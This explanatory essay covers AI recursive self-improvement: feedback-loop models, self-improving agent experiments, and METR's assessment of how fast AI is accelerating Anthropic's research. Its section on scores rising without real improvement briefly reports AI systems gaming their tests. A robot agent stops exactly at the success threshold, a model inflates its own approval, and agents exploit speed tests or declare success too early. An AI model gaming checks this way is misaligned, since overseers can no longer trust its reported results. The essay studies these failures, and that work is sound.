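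The evidence is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues report Gundlach's estimate that efficiency grew only 1.5-fold a year at small scale, against 2.5-fold at the frontier, even though plenty of academics were working at small scale throughout. But the training time needed to match GPT-2, which is small by present standards, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. So large gains are possible at a modest fixed target, at least when many people pursue it.

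Some algorithms yield larger gains as compute grows. This dependence on scale is a more serious obstacle to acceleration on fixed chips than to reaching AGI early. As long as developers keep adding compute, the gains continue, and AI that finds these algorithms sooner still brings AGI closer.

### Data, and gains in only part of the process

More efficient training helps little if no useful data is left to train on. Cunningham and colleagues cite Millidge (2025), who argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Developers have learned to filter out poor text, choose better examples, and write tasks that teach a model particular skills. Filtering can give a large boost, but only once, because the same bad text can't be removed twice.

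Tasks for later training are easier to keep producing, because AI can write them and check the answers. Cunningham and colleagues also cite Ho and colleagues, who argue the opposite view, that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the data they have. If so, better algorithms relieve the shortage of data as well as compute.

Data could limit self-improvement more after AGI than before it. Before AGI, human experts can still show a model how to do work it has not mastered. Chan and colleagues doubt that people could produce useful demonstrations for systems that already outperform them.

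Even with enough data and chips, acceleration can end as a growth spurt if AI improves only one of two necessary stages of training. Cunningham and colleagues write the overall efficiency as

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

where A₁ stays fixed and AI raises A₂. If the two start out equal, a 1 per cent gain in A₂ at first raises overall efficiency by 0.5 per cent. After A₂ has doubled once, the figure is 0.33 per cent, and after three doublings it is 0.11 per cent. The automated researchers may be finding improvements to their own stage faster than ever, but s, which measures the effect of overall efficiency on research, no longer gets much to work with.

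A measured r × s above 1 would therefore not guarantee lasting acceleration, because it could come from a temporary spurt. Such a spurt could still matter a great deal, since a company that needed only one more doubling of overall efficiency to reach AGI would almost get it from the spurt alone.

### Cheaper AI researchers and more chips

Besides improving training algorithms to produce more capable models, AI can find ways to run a finished model with less compute, so that the same chips support more AI researchers. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, the strengths of these two feedback loops add together. If the capability loop had a strength of 0.7 and the efficiency loop a strength of 0.4, neither would sustain acceleration alone, but together they would exceed the required threshold of 1.

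They think the feedback loop through running costs is weak at present. In a METR test, agents working to speed up the training of a small language model found cheap improvements at first, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. More AI labour of the same quality would not have achieved much more. People spent about $2,500 for each additional 1 per cent of speed, but their returns diminished much more slowly.

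Revenue creates another loop. Better AI earns more money, which buys chips for larger training runs, which produce better AI. Companies can also use the chips to run experiments and AI researchers. The loop could accelerate progress even if the one through algorithms were too weak to do so, because the stock of chips would grow.

Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition that adds up the loops through software, training compute and research compute, but they have not yet estimated the total. The figures they collect allow a crude estimate. Revenue at AI companies has roughly tripled each year. If better models account for all of that growth, each index point raises revenue by about 8 per cent. If companies also convert this extra revenue into proportionally more chips, and compute makes up two thirds of research spending, the loop through training compute has a strength of about 0.5 and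 the loop through research compute about 0.3. Adding the 0.56 for software gives a total of about 1.4, well above the threshold. If better models explain only half of the revenue growth and the software loop has the lower strength of 0.31, the total is about 0.7.

This range is too wide to show whether the combined loops are self-sustaining, but it shows that a calculation that holds chips fixed leaves out much of the feedback. The frontier of the Epoch index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, with no sign of acceleration. Investors, rather than customers, have funded much of the spending, and their willingness to do so depends on what they expect AI to earn.

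The loop through revenue is slower than the loop through software because it depends on construction, which local opposition can slow further. Americans' objections led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Revenue also cannot triple every year for long. If a company earned $100 billion this year and tripled its revenue annually, within seven years it would be earning more than the whole world now produces in a year.

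After that, the loop could continue only if AI made the economy itself grow much faster. There is little sign of this yet. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. The revenue loop is therefore more likely to help developers reach AGI than to sustain a takeoff for long afterwards, unless AGI makes it much faster to build chips and power plants.

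### Recursive criticality

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes self-improvement with a reproduction number like the one that determines whether an epidemic spreads:

ℛ = (potential gain × share that gets through) ÷ rate at which progress gets harder

The potential gain is how much an improvement in AI's research ability could raise later research productivity. Some of that gain is lost, for example because reviewers cannot keep up or because a promising method never reaches the next model. If ℛ is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle. Suppose the potential gain is 3, half of it gets through, and the rate in the denominator is 2. ℛ is then 0.75. If the company improves its review process so that 80 per cent gets through, ℛ rises above the threshold to 1.2, even though the model is no smarter.

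This is essentially the same balance as r × s, but Burtsev adds the delay before an improvement increases research ability. More money and staff can speed up progress without changing ℛ. When ℛ has only just passed 1, the extra progress compounds so slowly that it looks like ordinary growth. ℛ could therefore already be above 1 even though the Epoch index shows a straight line.

Delay also limits how fast a lead can compound. However much research a company does, a small lead can grow at a yearly rate of at most ln ℛ divided by the delay in years. With ℛ at 1.5 and a delay of six months, the lead takes at least ten months to double. To go faster, the company would have to shorten the delay, and Ord thinks generation time probably has a lower limit.

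In Burtsev's model, self-amplification can also end before AGI. His illustrative scale runs from 0 for today's AI to 1 for the limit of the present research approach, with AGI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. Progress gets harder at a rate of 2/(1 − x), where x is the position on the scale, so the rate is 2 today, 4 at AGI and 10 at superintelligence. If the gain that gets through stays at 3, improvements stop compounding at 0.33, before AGI. If it stays at 6, they keep compounding past AGI but stop at 0.67, before superintelligence. Progress continues in both cases, but each gain no longer produces a larger one. A new research approach could also move the limit. Burtsev did not estimate these numbers from data, so they illustrate possible outcomes without indicating how likely those outcomes are.

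He also extends the model to several companies that learn from one another. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own improvements and gain another 0.4 from the other's. Neither could sustain acceleration alone, but the pair has a combined number of 1.1. The 9 per cent estimate relies only on reports from Anthropic, so even if accurate, it could miss an acceleration across the industry. Companies could learn less from one another if they kept their methods secret, though engineers who change jobs take much of what they know with them.

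## What have experiments with self-improving systems shown?

Experiments show the feedback in AI research more directly than estimates based on surveys, spending and staff numbers do. Researchers give an AI system software to improve, often its own, and let it repeat a cycle in which it proposes a change, a test scores the result, and the better version goes into the next round.

Most published experiments with self-improving systems have raised the target score. Few have tested whether the system also got better at finding improvements, which would make progress speed up.

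### Better products and better improvers

Suppose an agent spends ten rounds improving a photo-sorting program and halves its errors. If the agent worked in the same way throughout, it has improved the program but is no better at improving programs. If it also rewrote its method of choosing what to try, it may have become better at improving them. To find out, a researcher would have to give the old and new versions of the agent the same unimproved program and the same budget, and compare how much each improves it.

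Wu, Xu and colleagues likewise say in their September 2026 survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, that repeated optimisation alone does not establish recursive improvement. According to the survey, AI systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they produce later ones. Existing studies have not shown self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

*The Last AI Built by Humans*, a preprint by 35 Chinese researchers, sorts self-improving systems into five levels, as The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) reports. At Level 1, AI carries out upgrades that people designed. At Level 2, it finds its own weak spots and decides how to fix them. At Levels 3 and 4, it also decides what to learn next and how to adapt after release. At Level 5, it can redesign the improvement process itself. The researchers placed 75.4 per cent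 of 491 papers at Levels 1 and 2, and only 5.9 per cent at Level 5.

These levels measure how much of the process AI controls, not how well it uses that control. A system that rewrote its improvement process and made it worse would still be at Level 5.

### Agents that rewrite their own software

*Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) notes that researchers now often use "recursive self-improvement" for loops that improve the software around a model without changing the model. An early example from 2023 is STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer. It began with a short program that prompted a language model for several improved versions of some code and kept the best. The researchers then had the program improve its own code in the same way for a few rounds. The model's weights, the tasks and the scoring stayed fixed.

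Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) examined 114 self-improvement studies in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* and judged that STOP included a proper test of the improver. Each round's version of the program worked on the same held-out tasks from the same starting solutions. The rewritten program was a better improver than the original when the underlying model was GPT-4, but not when it was GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. This fits the old idea that a system needs some minimum ability before it can usefully change itself, though three models are too few to locate that threshold.

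Like Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) rewrites its own code, but it tests each change instead of proving that the change will help. It is a coding agent consisting of a language model and the software that lets the model open files, edit code and run programs. The agent can rewrite this software, but not the model's weights or the coding problems used to score each new version. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) explains that the system keeps an archive of varied earlier agents so that it can develop promising changes along several lines. Li, Li and Li (2026) report that after 80 rounds, the agent's success rate had risen from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it had risen from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

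The designers assumed that an agent that is better at fixing bugs is also better at rewriting itself, since both are programming tasks. Chen and colleagues cite later work in which an agent's own score diverged from the performance of its descendants. The designers also ran a version whose improver stayed fixed, and it did worse. But after a few rounds the two versions were working on different agents, so the comparison shows that self-rewriting helped over the whole run, but not that a later improver was better than an earlier one.

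*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested self-improvement on AI research tasks rather than coding problems. In its system, AIDE², one agent works on tasks such as training a model to make accurate predictions, while a second agent rewrites the first agent's code. The models' weights, the tasks and the spending limit for each task stayed fixed. In eight days the second agent proposed 99 rewrites. The system accepted seven, which raised the first agent's score from 0.703 to 0.778. Staff at Weco AI, the company behind AIDE², had spent two years developing an agent that scored 0.749.

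The best new agent matched or beat the human-built one on four outside benchmarks, including a weather-forecasting problem unlike any of the tasks used to select it. It spread its effort over several strategies instead of always refining its best solution so far. Its prompts were also 7 to 50 times shorter, so the same money could buy more attempts. Srikanth and colleagues could not tell which changes produced the gains.

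Despite the paper's title, the second agent, which was Weco's human-built agent, did not change during this run. The main result is therefore that a fixed improver optimised another agent of similar design. The eight-day result depended partly on the two years of human work.

### Improving how models are trained

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, searches for better algorithms. A language model edits a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions are edited again. People choose the problem and supply the test. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He et al., 2026) credits AlphaEvolve with new results on a range of open problems, including a faster way to multiply matrices.

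AlphaEvolve has helped to improve Gemini, the family of models it runs on, but this feedback is weak. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made one component of Gemini's training code 23 per cent faster, which cut total training time by 1 per cent. Such a gain is equivalent to less than two days of progress at the recent pace, by the calibration of Cunningham and colleagues.

Anthropic tracks how good its models are at this kind of work by giving each one the same code for training a small language model and asking it to make the code run faster. The speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. Because the task stays the same, the models can be compared fairly directly, and the later ones are far better at it. But people built those later models, with growing help from AI, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from self-improvement. A company's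 main training code also has much less waste left to remove than the code in this test.

Shi and colleagues at Amazon let agents handle the later stages of training for a language model with 30 billion parameters. Earlier public experiments had mostly used models about the size of GPT-2, which are some 240 times smaller and can take only minutes per trial. In each of four rounds, eight agents started from the same base model and human-checked training code. Seven tried changes, such as a different mix of training data, while one reran the baseline to show how much scores varied by chance. Another agent then compared the results and planned the next round, but it could not change the base model, the evaluation or its own standing instructions.

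| Round | Internal test score | Public leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (human-written starting point) | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The leaderboard belonged to an NVIDIA competition on reasoning puzzles. The best human entry scored 0.87, and the automated one ranked 8th of about 4,000. The planning agent could see the leaderboard between rounds, so the final score is not a fully independent check. Shi and colleagues also ran the four rounds only once. They used the system to train models with 120 billion and 550 billion parameters as well, but had no human results for comparison.

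The gains shrank from two points a round to one, though the scores were already close to the best human score. Every round started from the original base model, and only the plan carried over from the previous round. The newly trained models were never used to do the research. The experiment shows that agents can run a costly training project with little supervision, but not what happens when the resulting model does the research.

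### Do later rounds go faster?

In most experiments, self-improvement has slowed over time. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) records 13 rounds of changes to the software around a model with 4 billion parameters. The score rose by 4.8 points in the first round, 1.7 in the second and 0.4 in the third. According to Chen and colleagues, ECG-RSI gained 13.1, 3.0 and 0.4 points on outside benchmarks in its three rounds. AIDE² accepted rewrites at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, with no sign that they were coming faster.

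An improver may make slower progress even as it gets better, because each round starts from a better system and the remaining improvements are harder to find. Gains can also grow without the improver getting better, if it reaches a stage where improvements are easy to find. A single run therefore shows only the combined effect of the improver's ability and the difficulty of the remaining improvements, the two factors in the condition r × s > 1. To separate them, researchers need to compare an old and a new improver that start from the same system.

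Chen and colleagues' audit includes 90 studies that call their own system recursively self-improving. Of these, 26 claim to have produced a better improver, but only four of the 26 compared an earlier and a later improver from identical starting points with the same budget. Two of the four were STOP and MetaRSI. In MetaRSI, researchers made two copies of the same system and let the original improver work on the first and an updated improver on the second. The first copy gained 4.9 points and the second gained 7.2.

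Srikanth and colleagues ran a similar comparison, which they call an ignition test. They compared the best agent from the first half of the AIDE² run with Weco's human-built agent at rewriting an agent to improve it. Each had three runs of 50 steps, starting from the same agent. The average final scores were 0.780 for the new agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The new agent got close to its final score in about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the human-built one, but results varied too much between runs to show which was better. Srikanth and colleagues called the test inconclusive and said that more runs would be prohibitively expensive.

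MetaRSI's result is the more encouraging of the two because the updated improver achieved almost one and a half times the original's gain, but it covers only one update. For progress to accelerate, each new improver would have to beat the last by enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of further improvement.

### How a score can rise without real improvement

A loop that keeps whatever scores highest will also keep changes that exploit flaws in the test or score well by luck. Chen and colleagues calculate the effect of luck using a simple model in which each measured score includes an independent random error. Suppose a system tries 99 worthless changes and accepts every one that beats the current best score. It will accept about four on average, and with a typical error of 2 points, the score will seem to rise by about 5.

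AIDE² accepted seven rewrites in its main run, and two and four in two repeat runs. The average of 4.3 is about what chance alone would produce in that model. The number of accepted rewrites is therefore weak evidence that AIDE² improved, and the case for improvement depends on its results on the outside benchmarks.

A system can also improve much more on the tasks used to score it than on unfamiliar ones. The Mendel Gödel Machine, a later coding agent that Chen and colleagues discuss, raised its accuracy on its 60 development tasks from 50.8 to 93.2 per cent. It gained only 10.0 and 13.3 points on two sets of unfamiliar problems.

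In other cases there is no real gain. In one robotics experiment, the system kept accepting changes that passed its tests, but the robot never completed its target task in 123 rounds. The test counted a reach as successful anywhere within a certain distance of the target, and the agent learned to stop exactly at that distance. In another study, a language model judged its own answers. Its approval rate rose from 72 to 94 per cent while the share of correct answers stayed at 20 per cent. Using a judge from another model family might not have helped much, because such judges also accepted many of the wrong answers.

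Such a mistake came to light in the third round of A-Evolve-Training. The agents concentrated on equation puzzles, which looked like the model's weakest area, and raised its score there from about 0.65 to as high as 0.82. The overall internal score rose by nine points, but the leaderboard score by only one. The planning agent then told the others to accept lower internal scores if the leaderboard score improved, which it did in the fourth round.

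Shi and colleagues regard this as a discovery by the automated system, because it changed what counted as evidence. The correction was useful, and it was a small case of AI improving the search process itself. But it was possible only because people had provided a second test and told the planning agent to trust it over the first. Judged by the internal score alone, the third round would have looked like the best of the four.

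Agents can improve without exploiting tests more. Srikanth and colleagues asked their agents to write faster chip code, then checked whether the code was still faster inside a real training program. The original agent wrote code that exploited the speed test in 55 per cent of cases, compared with 32 per cent for the final agent and 39 per cent for Weco's human-built agent. Nobody had selected the agents to exploit the test less. One possible reason for the drop is that the final agent added a reminder to its prompts that hidden data would decide the score. The final agent also repaired a faulty scoring script that failed every test case whenever one failed. This repair was helpful, but an agent that can repair its own test could presumably also weaken it.

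### Whole research projects

In all of these experiments, people decided what counted as success. In ordinary research, someone also has to choose a question and judge whether the answer is worth having. In 2025, an automated system called the AI Scientist attempted more of this process. It generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Chan and colleagues describe this result as an early proof of concept. The system's makers submitted three papers and one passed, and workshops usually have lower standards than the conferences that host them.

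Experts' high ratings of AI-generated research ideas also call for caution. Srikanth and colleagues cite a follow-up study in which these ideas lost some of their advantage over human ones once researchers carried them out. They also cite a study of automated research in which agents strayed from the intended method or declared success too early.

Agents have done better on a problem that people had already defined. Anthropic asked them whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one, a question in AI safety. According to Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained*, two human researchers made modest progress in about a week, while the agents came close to solving the problem in more than 800 hours of combined work. If each person worked 40 hours, their combined total was 80 hours, about a tenth of the agents' total. The result shows what a large amount of AI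 labour can do, but not that an agent achieves more per hour than a person.

### What follows for AGI and for takeoff

These experiments support the weak claim that self-improvement can bring AGI sooner. Given a good test, AI can find real improvements to agents and training methods with little human help, and a company can use them even if the system that found them never gets better. Ordinary optimisation is enough to bring the next model sooner, for example if an automated search takes a week to find a mix of training data that would have taken a team a month.

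John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said in Mint's article *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* that efforts to have AI train and improve new AI systems had brought minor improvements, not big creative leaps. The experiments described here mostly fit that judgement, since their best results came close to strong human work or somewhat exceeded it. They therefore lend little support to the strong claim, which requires AI to overcome an obstacle that would have stopped human researchers.

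Most of the experiments also involve work that is easy to check. Of the 90 studies that Chen and colleagues analysed most closely, 65 were in fields where a program or a known answer could show whether the system had succeeded. The experiments provide little evidence about whether the same methods would improve a model's judgement in law or management.

The results provide even less evidence about takeoff after AGI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) considers an explosive move from AGI to superintelligence most plausible if systems can improve themselves fully autonomously over a wide range of abilities. In the experiments, people chose the goal, the test and the starting model, and the systems were far short of AGI.

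The shrinking gains are not good evidence against a fast takeoff, because progress has to level off when a model's weights cannot change and its score cannot exceed 100 per cent, however quickly an AI that trained its own successors might advance. A more informative experiment would let each newly trained model do the research for the next one over several generations, then have every generation improve the same starting model. If each generation beat the last by a growing margin, that would be evidence of a strengthening feedback loop. That evidence would still come from systems below AGI, and the loop could weaken or strengthen once AI no longer depended on people for the hardest parts of the work.

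## How much is AI already speeding up its own development?

People at AI companies already use AI on far larger projects than those in the published experiments. To find out how much this speeds up research, a company can count the work that AI does, ask employees how much more they get done, time people with and without AI, or measure how quickly its models improve. Each method measures research progress more directly than the one before. For example, AI could write nearly all of a company's code without the next model arriving any sooner. Measuring how quickly models improve would show whether progress has accelerated, but not whether AI is the cause.

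### Counting the work that AI does

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. That share does not measure how much time anyone saved. An engineer who spends as long describing and checking a function as she once spent typing it will finish no sooner, even if Claude writes all her code.

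The eightfold rise since 2024 in the code each engineer merges is somewhat more informative, although Anthropic said it almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The rise began in 2025, when Claude started running code itself instead of only suggesting it. If Claude wrote exactly 80 per cent of the merged code, the remaining fifth would be 1.6 times what engineers wrote in 2024, which is unlikely now that they mostly direct and review Claude. Either Claude's share was closer to 90 per cent, or the 80 per cent and eightfold figures cover different code.

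Code is only part of research. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) describes broader metrics that Anthropic published in September 2026. By the company's rating, Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic acknowledged that its own models made the ratings. If they consistently overrate AI's part, the true share is below 26 per cent, but that bias could hardly produce such a large rise if the true share had stayed constant.

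Even if this share is accurate, it is a poor measure of how much AI speeds up research. If the work that Claude leads used to take 26 per cent of researchers' time and now took none, this alone would make research at most 1.35 times faster. Claude also helps with the other 74 per cent, which adds to the speed-up. But people have to supervise the work it leads, and they may not have thought some of that work worth doing before, both of which would make the speed-up smaller.

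OpenAI announced a similar milestone in *Research acceleration* (September 2026). By its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined research tasks which would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. But on tasks of four to eight hours, more than half of the agents' successes still needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). How much time such an intern can save depends on how long each intervention takes. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI claims "strong progress" towards its next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

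### What people report

Self-reports come closer to answering the question, since people can account for the time they spend checking AI's work. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. The median respondent estimated that they did tasks three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much AI raised the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording. METR had expected this gap because people also use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard that adds little to a project.

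The answers were only roughly consistent. METR asked people how long they would have needed to produce equally valuable work without AI, and how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire instead. Extra staff duplicate effort and have to coordinate, so the number of copies should be higher than the ratio of the time needed without AI to the time spent with it. METR found no clear sign that it was, which suggests that people did not calculate their answers very carefully.

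METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. Two of them had public work that METR could inspect, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR thought agents were doing an impressive amount of productive work in only one of the seven cases, and even there it suspected that the gain was in speed or quantity, not value. The sample may also lean towards enthusiasts, because only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group.

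Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. In October 2026, users of its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. These figures came from informal Slack polls and interviews. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the polls very weak evidence. People answered with little effort, and one person's gain doesn't produce an equal gain for the whole company. Even by Greenblatt's rule for a fixed supply of compute, a real twelvefold gain would make research almost four times faster, which is more than any of METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration.

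Anthropic's earlier surveys were even weaker. It questioned fewer than 20 people for each of the Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 system cards. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it found that the company had counted one missing answer as negative, which matters in such a small group. METR recommended larger samples and finer response options. In the report on its own survey, METR added that companies should ask managers or productivity researchers about the value their colleagues produce, since they may judge it less generously than the colleagues themselves do.

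### Timing people with and without AI

The best reason to distrust self-reports is a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked through 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. According to METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025), tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, yet the developers believed it had made them faster. A task that would have taken an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it, and they thought it had taken less than 50.

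METR also tried an AI agent alone on a few of the tasks. Its code often passed all the automated tests but very rarely passed a manual review. A developer who accepted such code would have had to fix it, which may explain some of the lost time.

The trial is out of date as a measure of what AI can do, but it remains relevant because the developers misjudged the effect of AI by about 40 percentage points, and METR knows of no other study that compared self-reports with an experiment on the same people. In the 2026 survey, the median respondent recalled a 1.3-fold gain in value in March 2025, around the time the trial measured a slowdown. These results don't contradict each other, because the two groups did different work, but they give reason to suspect that the estimates for 2026 are too high as well.

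METR then began a larger trial with newer tools, but the data were hard to interpret, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Some developers relied on AI so heavily that they refused to take part, because they would have had to do half of their tasks without it. Others withheld tasks they did not want to do by hand. AI likely helped most with those tasks, so the trial probably understated its benefit.

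A better trial design could reduce this problem but not remove it. People who have AI take on different work from people who don't, so any fixed list of tasks suits one situation better than the other. Trials also become more expensive as AI improves, because researchers must pay for the extra hours that the tasks take without it.

### How fast are Anthropic's models improving?

METR examined the pace of progress itself in its assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, because models can improve faster even if nobody can say how many hours AI saved. METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. According to the newsletter thezvi, which quotes the report at length, Anthropic shared benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15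 key employees. Anthropic refused a few requests for data.

METR based its finding of two years' progress in one year mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the company's models gained points on this index 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

Anthropic had reported a lower figure, 1.7, in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer, unreleased Anthropic models, listed in the report as Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026.

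The confidence interval covers only part of the uncertainty. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes models from other developers. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

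The estimate is so sensitive because a company trains only a few leading models a year. Suppose a company's models used to improve by 10 points a year. The company then tests models at the start, middle and end of the following year, and the later two score 9 and 19 points more than the first. A straight line fitted to the three scores rises by 19 points a year, or 1.9 times the old rate. If choosing different benchmarks lowers the last score by 3 points, the ratio falls to 1.6.

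It is also hard to tell a faster pace from a single jump over so short a period. The same company would gain 19 points if it had continued at 10 points a year and one unusually good idea had added another nine, but the next year it would gain only 10. Zvi Mowshowitz points out that, from public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped with Claude Mythos and otherwise continued at its old rate. The unreleased models are evidence against this because they continue the steeper trend.

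People had already disagreed about whether Mythos itself was ahead of the trend. Benjamin Todd, who writes about the pace of AI progress, reported that outside observers thought the model was on trend on Epoch's index. On Anthropic's version, it seemed to represent about six months of progress in little more than two. A commenter objected that both readings came from the same Anthropic data. If so, the difference came from how people analysed the scores.

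The index has other weaknesses. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of Anthropic's analysis in the Mythos Preview system card, notes that most benchmarks were too easy for the model, which made its score less certain. Few models had results on both the public benchmarks and Anthropic's internal ones, so the two sets were hard to combine.

The bias of benchmarks towards easily checked tasks also matters for the index. In another study, METR found that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. If Anthropic's models are improving faster at passing tests than at useful work, the index overstates the acceleration. It could also understate the acceleration, because automating more research tasks might speed up progress more than past scores indicate.

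1.4 may be more relevant than 1.9 for estimating when AGI will arrive. METR warned that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow. A company that is behind can speed up by adopting methods that others have found, which does not bring AGI closer unless the company then overtakes them. But METR had inside data only from Anthropic. If other companies' unreleased models are also ahead of the public trend, 1.4 is too low for the industry.

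### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

Anthropic could also have sped up by adding chips or staff, or through a run of good human ideas. METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

Anthropic had reached a similar view of that earlier period. In the Mythos Preview system card, it attributed the upward bend in its index to advances by human researchers. In its August 2026 risk report, it was still fairly confident that AI had not caused the 2025 speed-up, although it thought AI had become a key reason the faster trend continued. Zinner (2026) quotes both statements in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*.

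If people started the acceleration in October 2025 and AI now causes most of it, then either the human contribution shrank as AI's grew, or the pace rose during the year and the 1.9-fold speedup is an average of slower and faster months. The second possibility is more worrying for anyone who fears a fast takeoff, because the current pace would be above that average.

The 80 per cent converts to a rough pace multiplier. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI supplied 0.72 of the 0.9 increase. Without that contribution the pace would have been 1.18, so AI made progress about 1.6 times faster. The table applies the same arithmetic to METR's other estimates, and also shows the results if AI caused only half of the acceleration.

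| Pace since October 2025, compared with before | Pace multiplier from AI, if it caused 80% of the acceleration | Pace multiplier from AI, if it caused half |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| 1.4 | 1.30 | 1.17 |
| 1.9 | 1.61 | 1.31 |
| 2.9 | 2.10 | 1.49 |

These multipliers leave out the help AI was already giving before October 2025. They would be somewhat higher if measured against a company with no AI tools.

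Kwa inferred an uplift of about 2.5 from Anthropic's code output. Under Greenblatt's rule, that implies a pace about 1.7 times as fast, which is close to 1.6. The margins of error are wide enough that the agreement could be partly luck, but it makes 1.6 more credible than the twelvefold gains in the Slack polls.

Anthropic's progress can't be compared with the same year without Claude, so estimates of AI's contribution rely on indirect evidence. METR found that surveys and interviews were consistent with AI doubling the pace of development, but were hard to interpret. Employees said that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people, rather than by contributing entirely on its own. METR saw some signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. The employees' account is compatible with Anthropic's claim that Claude leads a quarter of its research, because a person still supervises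 that work.

METR found no significant shortage of new algorithms, data or compute that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this, because its view of several bottlenecks changed as it received more detailed information. Even without such a bottleneck, the pace of progress might not keep rising by itself. That depends on whether each further index point raises research productivity enough (by about 15 per cent, in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration).

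### How much can outsiders check?

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report of about 100 pages. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including forecasts of future models' scores and the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could say that it had relied on evidence that was removed, but not what that evidence showed. METR conceded that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

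McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about. The argument is reasonable, but it would justify withholding any evidence specific enough to explain the speed-up, so outsiders would see less as the acceleration increased.

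The redactions weaken some conclusions more than others. The 1.9 figure is close to the 1.7 Anthropic had published, and anyone can follow how METR derived it. The claim that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration is much harder to assess. Even full access might not settle it, since METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine them.

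METR's funding and earlier expectations give some reason to trust its judgement. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models. Its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Members of the team still disagreed about how to interpret the results. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

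### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's safety policy gives two ways to cross its threshold for automated research. One is to build a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which Anthropic does not think it is close to doing. The other is a doubling of overall progress, plausibly caused by AI. Cotra thought the company had already reached that doubling. To count under the policy, the trend must also be likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues, and doubling researchers' productivity is not enough.

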